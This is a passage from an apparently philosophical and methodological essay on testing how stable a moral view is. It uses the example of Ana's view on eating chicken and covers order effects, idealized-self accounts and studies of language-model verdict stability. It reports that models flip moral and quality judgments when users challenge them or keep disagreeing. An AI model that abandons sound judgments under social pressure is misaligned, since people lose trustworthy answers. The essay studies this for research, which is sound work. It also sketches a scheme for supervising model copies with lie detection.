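Even if the tester settles all this, the order in which idealized Ana learns things may affect which views she ends up holding. This could happen without any error or missing information. Carlsmith compares the effect of order to ordinary life, where someone meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her and starts reading Seneca.

Suppose Ana is sure that kicking a dog is wrong but has never thought about why. She is going to hear two arguments.

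- The dog argument says that kicking a dog is wrong because a dog's pain matters for its own sake. A chicken's pain matters in the same way, so it is wrong to eat chickens from broiler sheds.
- The reciprocity argument says that we owe duties only to beings that can owe us duties in return. Chickens can't, so eating them wrongs nobody. Kicking a dog is wrong only because it hurts the owner and makes the kicker crueler.

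| | Dog argument first | Reciprocity argument first |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana accepts | A dog's pain matters for its own sake | We owe duties only to beings that can owe us duties |
| Why she rejects the second argument | She owes the dog something, and it owes her nothing | She can already explain why kicking a dog is wrong |
| Her final view | Eating chicken is wrong | Eating chicken is permissible |

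The order in which Ana hears the arguments affects how she uses her judgment about the dog. If she hears the dog argument first, she has a counterexample to reciprocity before anyone mentions it. If she hears about reciprocity first, she uses it to explain her judgment, and the dog argument has nothing left to explain. Both versions of Ana end up with the same information, and each can say exactly where the other went wrong.

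The argument from marginal cases might break the tie, since newborn babies can't owe anyone duties either. But the Ana who believes in reciprocity may reply that babies will grow up, or that harming them wrongs their parents. Unlike the other Ana, she has a reason to look for such replies. The tester could also tell each Ana about the other. Both might then lose confidence, but only if they think such disagreement is a reason for doubt, and the tester would have to build in that opinion too.

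The order in which idealized Ana hears the arguments also matters when she screens them for the real Ana. If she heard the dog argument first, she'll reject the reciprocity argument because it rests on a premise she thinks is false. The real Ana then hears only the dog argument and may well give up her view. If idealized Ana heard the reciprocity argument first, she'll reject the dog argument, and the real Ana's view will survive.

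Ana could hear twenty arguments in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and perhaps nearly all of those orders would lead her to the same view. We would have to measure how much order affects real hearers. This example shows only that order can affect someone who has full information and reasons carefully.

### Too much for one person

Philosophers have also doubted that anyone could have all the relevant information. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, criticized the idea that a person's good is what she would prefer if she were fully informed. To compare the lives open to her, she would need to know what each is like, and she may be able to learn some of what she needs to know only by living those lives.

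*Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of the paper, describes two ways she might do that. She could live the lives one after another, but each would change how she experienced the next. In Sobel's example, someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but then her verdicts might contradict each other, and someone would have to decide how to combine them.

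Ana has a smaller version of this problem. She might need to have eaten chicken with her family every Sunday for thirty years to know what giving it up would mean, but she would need never to have eaten meat to know how it seems to someone raised without it.

Rosati (1995) also criticizes the idea of a bird's-eye perspective on all of one's options in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. She worries that the fully informed person would no longer care about the same things. For instance, an ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends. If the woman has little empathy, the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to her. Similarly, to imagine a hen's life vividly, idealized Ana may need more sympathy than Ana has. If idealized Ana then turns against eating chicken, the added sympathy may explain her verdict as much as the added information does.

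Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information account against Rosati. He thinks changes in what a person wants can be welcome if they come from knowing more, and that a good enough memory could hold different points of view together. That seems right for some changes. If Ana stopped liking a restaurant after seeing its kitchen, we would still consider her the same person.

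But informing her may still have drawbacks. Loeb (1995) argues that full-information theories try to satisfy two intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and that no single theory can satisfy both. In Ana's case, the more her adviser knows, the less the adviser's concerns may resemble her own. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related worry that the limits idealization removes help shape how we value things. Ana may treasure Sunday dinners with her grandmother partly because there won't be many more of them.

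These objections are weaker against a test of one moral view than against a theory of the best possible life, because Ana doesn't need to rank every life she could lead. Some philosophers who appeal to an idealized self also require much less than full information. Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine her options accurately. But anyone who limits the test to relevant information still has to decide which information is relevant.

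A mind large enough to take everything in might solve Sobel's problem, but it creates another. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with patterns of light that bounce between tiny flowing mirrors. The patterns aren't conscious, but this version says they are kind of like happiness and that choosing a field of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. The real Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or has become an alien. He also asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult a galaxy-brained version of the dog and, if not, what makes humans different.

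### Why correct Ana at all?

Many philosophers who appeal to idealized selves are subjectivists, who think that people's attitudes make things valuable. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what entitles them to set aside the attitudes people actually have. He compares idealizing to charging a watch's batteries. Charging them makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and that reason for charging it would disappear. Similarly, if Ana's attitudes determine whether eating chicken is acceptable, correcting them looks arbitrary.

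Subjectivists could say they idealize because actual desires give implausible answers, as when someone longs to marry a person who would make her miserable. Enoch thinks this patches the theory to fit answers they already believe. He allows that the position is stronger for someone who openly proposes to reform our ideas about value.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies to Enoch with the example of an ice cream taste test. To find out which flavor someone likes best, an experimenter might have her cleanse her palate, keep her hunger constant, and vary the order. We can see that these steps help without knowing her favorite in advance, because each gives her a more accurate impression of the flavors. Sobel thinks subjectivists idealize for the same reason. If a person wants something because she is misinformed about it, in a sense she wants the thing she falsely imagines,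 and accurate information connects her desire to the real thing.

Sobel makes a good case for some corrections. If buying a supermarket chicken means paying for a certain kind of shed, Ana should know what the shed is like before anyone takes her to approve of the purchase. But idealizers usually want to correct more than missing information. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet sadistically wants a coworker to suffer and wishes she didn't. She may picture the coworker's suffering accurately, so idealizers need some other reason to side with her wish over her desire. They also need one to make Ana's principles consistent or her temper calmer.

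Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. A tester who thinks that moral questions have answers independent of anyone's attitudes can avoid this dispute, because idealizing Ana is then like charging a watch. But to know which changes would make her more accurate, the tester would need an independent standard to check her against, like a second clock, and ethics has no agreed standard of that kind.

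### Agreement among many idealized selves

If different idealizations produce different Anas, a tester could ask what most of them agree on. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed something similar for a superintelligent AI system in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The system would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", but only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. He calls the unpredictability or randomness of an extrapolation its "spread". Where the spread is large, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide.

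Yudkowsky would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. By the same rule, if 80 percent of idealized versions of Ana objected to eating chicken for reasons she couldn't follow, she should perhaps avoid signing a thirty-year contract with a poultry farm, but she wouldn't yet have to join a campaign against one.

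The percentage depends on which idealizations the tester includes. Suppose 80 percent of the Anas who reflect by reading still think eating chicken is permissible, compared with 30 percent of those who reflect by visiting farms. An equal mix gives 55 percent, nine readers for every visitor gives 75 percent, and nine visitors for every reader gives 35 percent. If the two figures were 98 and 96 percent, the mix would hardly matter, so near-unanimity is much stronger evidence than a majority.

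Carlsmith expects his possible idealized selves to agree on some things. He doubts that many of them would try to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as they could, so he can safely call those things mistakes. But he also raises the possibility that a single bad idea would take over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they did to avoid it, and that they would all agree because they had failed in the same way.

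When the idealized selves disagree, it may be wrong to demand an answer. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compares this to baldness. A good definition of baldness shouldn't count only one of two nearly identical heads as bald, and a good account of well-being similarly needn't rank every pair of lives. If half the informed selves prefer one life and half prefer the other, perhaps neither life is better. Ana's view could likewise be neither stable nor unstable under this standard, and a tester could legitimately report that result.

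### Small steps

Ana could improve a little at a time instead of jumping to a distant idealized self. A commenter under Carlsmith's essay suggests taking "little baby steps", with each step approving the next. If Ana is tired, she asks to sleep before answering. Once rested, she wants someone to correct her factual mistakes. After that, she asks for the best case on each side and a month to think, and when the month is over, she decides what comes next.

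Requiring the earlier self to agree to a change makes the later self's approval much harder to fake. Ana may praise her year on the poultry farm after she returns, but her praise counts only if she had chosen to go beforehand. A single change that left her caring only about paperclips would fail, since no one like Ana would agree to it.

A long series of steps can still go wrong. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of being a mistake that the previous Ana would miss, the chance that all 200 steps are sound is about 13 percent. The first steps also matter a great deal. Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each endorsed by its own standards. Small steps don't settle the two-order example either, because an Ana who hears the dog argument first can approve every step toward thinking that eating chicken is wrong. Luis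 will refuse the first step, so his view will never change.

The commenter admits most of this, saying that the method quickly loses its value once it has fixed the most obvious problems, and that even its simplest steps involve value judgments because a person's desires conflict and a step can shift the balance between them. For example, if pity for hens keeps Ana awake at night, letting her sleep on the question might weaken the pity and so favor one side.

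One safeguard is to keep checking how far the extrapolation has moved from the present Ana. Yudkowsky measures this "distance" by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, Ana would readily agree once someone explained the result. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible, as the real Carlsmith finds the patterns of light. A tester could stop before that point, though Ana might then miss some moral progress she can't yet understand.

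Another safeguard is supervision, which would be practical for a language model because testers can copy the model. A different commenter under Carlsmith's essay imagines sending several copies into a locked room to follow a risky line of thought. A supervising copy reads their conclusion only if they all pass a lie detector test when they deny having encountered an idea that takes over minds. This would catch copies that knew something had gone wrong. But a reader whom the novel had converted to egoism would pass the test, because she would sincerely believe that it hadn't harmed her.

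### The idealized self as a rule of thumb

The first commenter thinks that asking what an idealized self would judge good is a useful heuristic but not a workable definition of goodness. It's most useful when people are too busy fending off a catastrophe to work out what is good, and can imagine a version of themselves in a safer position whom they would trust more. Carlsmith agrees that this is reasonable. He now treats his various idealized selves as advisers, and thinks it's up to him how far to defer to each. He puts a lot of trust in one of them, a ghost that can go anywhere in space and time but isn't much smarter than he is. He finds it easier to know what he's dealing with than with a galaxy-sized brain.

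Used this way, the standard gives the tester a short list of corrections. Ana should be rested, have her facts about chickens right, know what a broiler shed looks like, and have read the best case on each side. The real Ana can meet all of these conditions within a month, so the tester doesn't have to predict what a hypothetical person would say. This also avoids the circularity, because the list isn't meant to include every good argument. The items still reflect someone's judgment, but other people can see and dispute them. A poultry farmer can object to including the shed, and a campaigner can ask to add the slaughterhouse.

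When the tester has to predict, Yudkowsky's advice for ordinary life seems sensible. He thinks people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering for somebody else's good, so a friend shouldn't go beyond what the person would readily agree to. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept her answer. As with Besch's proposal, a tester couldn't overrule Ana's answer just by predicting what a better-informed Ana would say.

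## Running a test and reporting the result

After a tester has chosen a standard, small decisions about how to run the test can still change the result. The clearest evidence comes from language models, because a tester can reset them between trials.

### One model, several verdicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each one in eleven ways, with instructions to keep the central conflict the same. Some rewrites changed only surface details, such as the weather. Others retold the story from another point of view or added a persuasive line, such as a claim that the narrator's friends all agreed with them. Four other models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten dilemmas.

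Surface edits changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts, persuasion 10.8 percent, and a new point of view 24.3 percent. For comparison, when the researchers gave a model the same unaltered text three times, its answers disagreed on 8.3 percent of dilemmas on average. Three answers have more chances to disagree than one, so surface edits may still have had a small effect, but most of their apparent effect could be noise.

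In 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, the verdict survived the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. A tester who tried only one of these changes would have called those verdicts stable or unstable depending on which one they tried. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even a careful retelling can change something morally relevant, such as how deliberate an act seems, so some of these flips may have been reasonable.

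The prompt format also affected the models' verdicts. On 100 unaltered dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict, rather than after, changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Giving the models the story with no instructions changed 55 percent. The 55 percent figure is less reliable because another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, and its labels matched those of human raters only about half the time.

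Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, challenged models after they had given a verdict. Their two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two answers to a prompt was better. These were judgments of quality, not moral judgments, but the results show how much the choice of challenge can matter:

| What happened after the first verdict | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
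| The same question again | 1% |
| A neutral request to reconsider | 0% |
| A challenge favoring either answer, whichever one the model had chosen | 19.4% |
| A challenge favoring the answer the model had rejected | 49% |

Part of the gap between the last two rows is unsurprising, because some of the challenges in the third row supported the model's own choice.

Dutta and Moharir also put 59 decisions through three challenges in a row. They first expressed doubt, then claimed that outside experts disagreed, and then gave reasons. After the first challenge, 10.2 percent of the decisions differed from the originals, compared with 39.0 percent after the second and 18.6 percent after the third. Of the 59 decisions, 27 (46 percent) changed at least once. A tester could have reported any of these four percentages, depending on when they stopped and what they counted.

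Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tested the moral judgments of 23 models that take both images and text, and found that larger or newer models were not reliably steadier. In some model families, the larger versions gave in more readily to a user who kept disagreeing, while in others they held out better.

All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released much more capable ones, so the percentages may be out of date. They also don't transfer directly to people because, unlike Ana, a model in a new conversation doesn't remember yesterday's argument or have a reputation for consistency to protect.

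### Professional philosophers and a runaway boxcar

People's moral judgments also depend on how the question is asked, and training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order in which two moral cases were presented affected the judgments of professional philosophers no less than those of other academics.

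The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In the Switch case, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. Half of the participants also rated Push, in which someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. The other half also rated Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path.

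| Participants and cases | Rated both cases the same when Switch came first | Rated both cases the same when Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics professors, Push or Drop | 26% | 56% |

Most of the change came from Switch. Its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on either side of the midpoint ("neither good nor bad").

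Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the researchers found no sign that the order of the cases affected them less. They also found no smaller effect among the 40 percent of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the subject. Because these groups were smaller, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it would be unwise to accept Ana's word that her mind is made up.

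Different people saw the cases in different orders, so the figures describe groups and don't show how many individuals would have answered differently in the other order. Participants also heard no argument between the two cases. Some may have reasoned from the first case to the second, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open whether that could be rational.

The evidence on general principles is weaker. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of cases also influenced which principles philosophers endorsed afterward. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. After one order of cases, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed it, compared with 46 percent after the other. In the 2015 study the figures were 59 and 62 percent, a difference small enough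 to be chance.

Order may affect some judgments more than others. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects judgments only of actions people normally find acceptable, and only when they have just judged another action unacceptable. The boxcar results mostly fit this, although the ratings of Push also moved a little. Most people find eating chicken acceptable, so Ana may judge it more harshly if the tester has just asked her about kicking a dog.

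### Why Ana's answers aren't independent

A tester can't reset Ana between arguments, so her earlier answers affect her later ones. If she has told the tester nine times that eating chicken is permissible, she may say so a tenth time to avoid looking fickle. Once an argument has changed her mind, she no longer holds the view that the next argument was supposed to test.

Adding people only partly solves this. Suppose thirty people hear ten arguments each and nobody gives up the view. That makes 300 answers, but answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by

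1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 2.8 and the 300 answers are worth about 107 independent ones. The upper limit on the reversal rate then rises from 1 percent to about 2.8 percent. If nobody changes their mind, the answers can't show what ρ is, so the tester has to take it from an earlier study.

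To test Ana herself instead of a group, the tester can space the arguments out, shuffle them, and treat the resulting limits as approximate.

### Before the first argument

The tester begins by writing down the exact view and what will count as giving it up. The second choice can substantially affect the result. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites changed 12.4 percent of verdicts, but only 58 percent of those changes altered whether the narrator was to blame. The rest were between options such as "only the narrator is at fault" and "everyone is at fault", and excluding these would reduce the rate to about 7 percent.

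The question needs fixed wording too. In another part of their study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers to choose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. The risky one was preferred by 79 percent when the options were described by how many people would die, and by 32 percent when equivalent options were described by how many would be saved. A tester can ask Ana both "Is it permissible?" and "Is it wrong?" before the test to see whether her answers agree, then use one wording throughout. Asking her on several days without presenting an argument will show how much her answers vary on their own.

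The tester should next choose a reference distribution that suits the decision the result will inform. If Ana wants to know whether her ordinary reading will change her mind, the tester can sample that reading. If she is about to debate a campaigner, sampling what campaigners say makes more sense. The tester should write down the reason for the choice before seeing any results, and ask someone who disagrees with Ana about chicken whether it seems fair.

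The tester then decides how much selection pressure the view should withstand. Testing Ana's view against someone who searches a hundred arguments would take about 5,800 clean draws, too many for one person. Ana can hear fewer arguments if someone else selects them. Marta takes a hundred fresh arguments, picks the one she thinks will work, and gives it to Ana. If she does this 59 times and never succeeds, her success rate is probably below 5 percent. Ana hears only 59 arguments this way, although Marta has to read 5,900. The result covers only selectors who are no better than Marta at predicting what will persuade Ana.

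### During the test and afterward

The tester should randomize the order of the arguments and record it. With a language model, the tester can run the same arguments in many orders on fresh copies. For example, only the last of Dutta and Moharir's three challenges gave reasons, and many decisions returned to the original after it. The reasons may have caused this, or the models may tend to return to their first answer after any third challenge. Running the challenges in other orders would help separate these explanations.

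Ana should also hear replies to the arguments. The tester should draw these by the same rule as the arguments, fix the number of turns, and vary who speaks last. The tester records reversals at any point as well as at the end, since the two rates can differ widely, as they did for the 59 decisions.

A week later, the tester asks Ana the original question again without reminding her of her earlier answer. If a decision depends on her view for more than a week, a second check after six months is worthwhile. Asking the same question of a few similar people who heard none of the arguments helps separate the effect of the test from the effect of news events. If Ana has changed her mind since the last session, the tester can ask her why.

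The last step is to report the result. Before the test begins, the tester should commit to reporting it, whatever it is. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to try several sets of arguments and publish only the one that Ana's view survived. If her view is unstable and each of four independent tests has a 20 percent chance of missing this, the chance that at least one makes her view look stable is 59 percent.

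### Ana's view under all four standards

Suppose a tester applies all four standards to Ana's view (the numbers here are invented). The tester uses the precise version about supermarket chicken, and counts a reversal when her confidence is below 50 percent at the end of a session. Over ten days without arguments, her confidence stays between 86 and 92 percent. The tester decides in advance to call the view stable on average only if the reversal rate is below 5 percent, at 95 percent statistical confidence.

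The tester starts with the arguments people raise. Software has logged the arguments about eating chicken that appeared on Ana's screen in January 2026. The tester draws sixty of them, weighted by how often they appeared, and shows her one a day. None makes her give up her view.

The tester uses two librarians as the trusted source and asks them to spend equal time on each side and keep their rejected drafts. Committed vegetarians approve the case against eating chicken, and poultry farmers approve the case for it. Ana hears twenty of the librarians' arguments, two a week. Two of the arguments make her give up her view, but she returns to it within a week each time, so the test can continue.

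The real Ana can hear two arguments for the first time in only one order, so the tester uses 40 fresh copies of a language model to stand in for her idealized self. The tester gives each copy a description of Ana's beliefs, accurate facts about chickens, and both the dog argument and the reciprocity argument. Of the 20 copies given the dog argument first, 17 give up the view, compared with 4 of the 20 given the reciprocity argument first.

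The tester runs the search through texts of up to 100 words last, because it is the most likely to change Ana and so spoil the other tests. Ana has agreed to read some false texts, provided the tester identifies them the same evening. A program writes 5,000 drafts, and the tester shows her the twelve the program predicts will work best. The ninth, an invented 38-word report about pain in chickens, makes her give up the view. She returns to the view once she learns the report is false.

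| Standard | How often the view was given up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments people actually raise | 0 of 60 arguments | Stable on average |
| All texts up to 100 words | 1 of the 12 texts shown | Unstable in the worst case |
| Trusted source | 2 of 20 arguments | Undecided |
| Idealized self | 17 of 20 copies in one order, 4 of 20 in the other | Depends on the order |

The result for the trusted source is undecided because two reversals in twenty are consistent with any reversal rate from about 1 to 32 percent, and the tester's 5 percent threshold falls within that range. Combining the two groups of copies would give 21 of 40, or about half, and hide the effect of order.

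Each test allows a one-sentence report:

- On arguments from her own screen in January 2026, Ana's reversal rate is probably below 5 percent, with no allowance for anyone choosing arguments to persuade her.
- At least one text of up to 100 words makes Ana give up the view, but the text is false, and she returned to the view when she learned this.
- Two of twenty arguments from a source that worked equally hard for both sides made Ana give up the view for less than a week, and the sample is too small to show whether her reversal rate is below 5 percent.
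- Simulated, better-informed versions of Ana gave up the view in 17 of 20 cases after hearing one argument first and in 4 of 20 after hearing the other first.

### How each result could mislead

Ana may have survived the sixty arguments from her feed because she stopped reading them. If so, she will answer very quickly, and her confidence may vary for the first few weeks and then stop changing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discarded answers that people gave in under four seconds, and a tester could set a similar limit. The tester could also mix in a few well-supported corrections of Ana's mistakes about other foods. If she ignores those too, surviving the sixty arguments is weak evidence that her view of chicken is stable.

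The search could also mislead readers into thinking that Ana's view can't withstand a good argument. She returned to the view after the correction, which shows that the false claim had moved her away from it. If a text's effect remains after a correction, the text may simply have unsettled her. Dutta and Moharir found something similar in models. In runs where the challenge could favor either answer, it changed many verdicts but moved the models toward the favored answer no more than a neutral request to reconsider did. To check for this, the tester could write an equally alarming text that supports eating chicken. If that also lowers Ana's confidence, the claim about pain probably isn't what moved her.

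Ana may be responding to the trusted librarians' reputation instead of their arguments. In the same runs, Dutta and Moharir's challenges that cited outside experts changed 31.7 percent of verdicts, more than the other kinds did. The tester can check for this by removing the librarians' names from a random half of the arguments. If only the named arguments change Ana's mind, she is probably deferring to the source, which may be sensible but isn't the same as being persuaded by the arguments. The test also needs to be longer. If arguments kept changing her mind one time in ten, it would take about 110 of them to show that the rate is above 5 percent, or just over a year at two a week.

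The copies of idealized Ana may reflect the language model more than they reflect her. To check this, the tester can brief forty more copies on her brother Luis. If they give up the view about as often and in the same pattern, the briefing made little difference, and the tester has mostly measured the model's own tendencies. The tester can also ask the copies to predict how Ana's confidence changed after each of the sixty arguments from her feed, and compare the predictions with her answers. The tester should also check the wording of the briefing. Retelling dilemmas in the third person changed 27.3 percent of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, so "Ana believes" and "I believe" might produce different results.

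### What a full report contains

Readers need more than one sentence if they want to repeat the test or dispute it. For Ana's feed, the full report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| View | It is morally permissible for a healthy adult who has other food to buy and eat chicken from an ordinary supermarket |
| Hearer and dates | Ana, February 1 to April 1, 2026 |
| Rule for a reversal | Confidence below 50% at the end of a session |
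| Answers without any argument | Ten, ranging from 86% to 92% |
| Reference distribution | Arguments about eating chicken on Ana's screen in January 2026, weighted by number of appearances |
| Reason for choosing it | Ana wants to know whether her ordinary reading will change her mind |
| Selection pressure allowed for | 0 bits |
| Draws | 60, in random order, covering 23 distinct arguments |
| Replies | One for each argument, drawn from the same feed |
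| Reversals | None at any point, none at the end of a session |
| Retest after a week | 88% confident |
| Result | Reversal rate below 4.9% at 95% confidence, if the draws were independent |
| Departures from the plan | Ana missed two days and heard two arguments on each of the next two |

A report on a language model should also give the model's exact version, its settings and the full wording of the instructions. Readers need the wording to know whether the model had to give its reasons before or after its verdict. Switching that order changed more than a fifth of the verdicts on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's unaltered dilemmas.

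When an argument causes a reversal, the report should normally print it in full so that readers can judge whether it is a good reason to stop eating chicken. An effective false text is an exception, because publishing it would give anyone who wants to mislead people like Ana a tested way to do it. The tester can describe such a text in the report and show the full text only to people checking the work.
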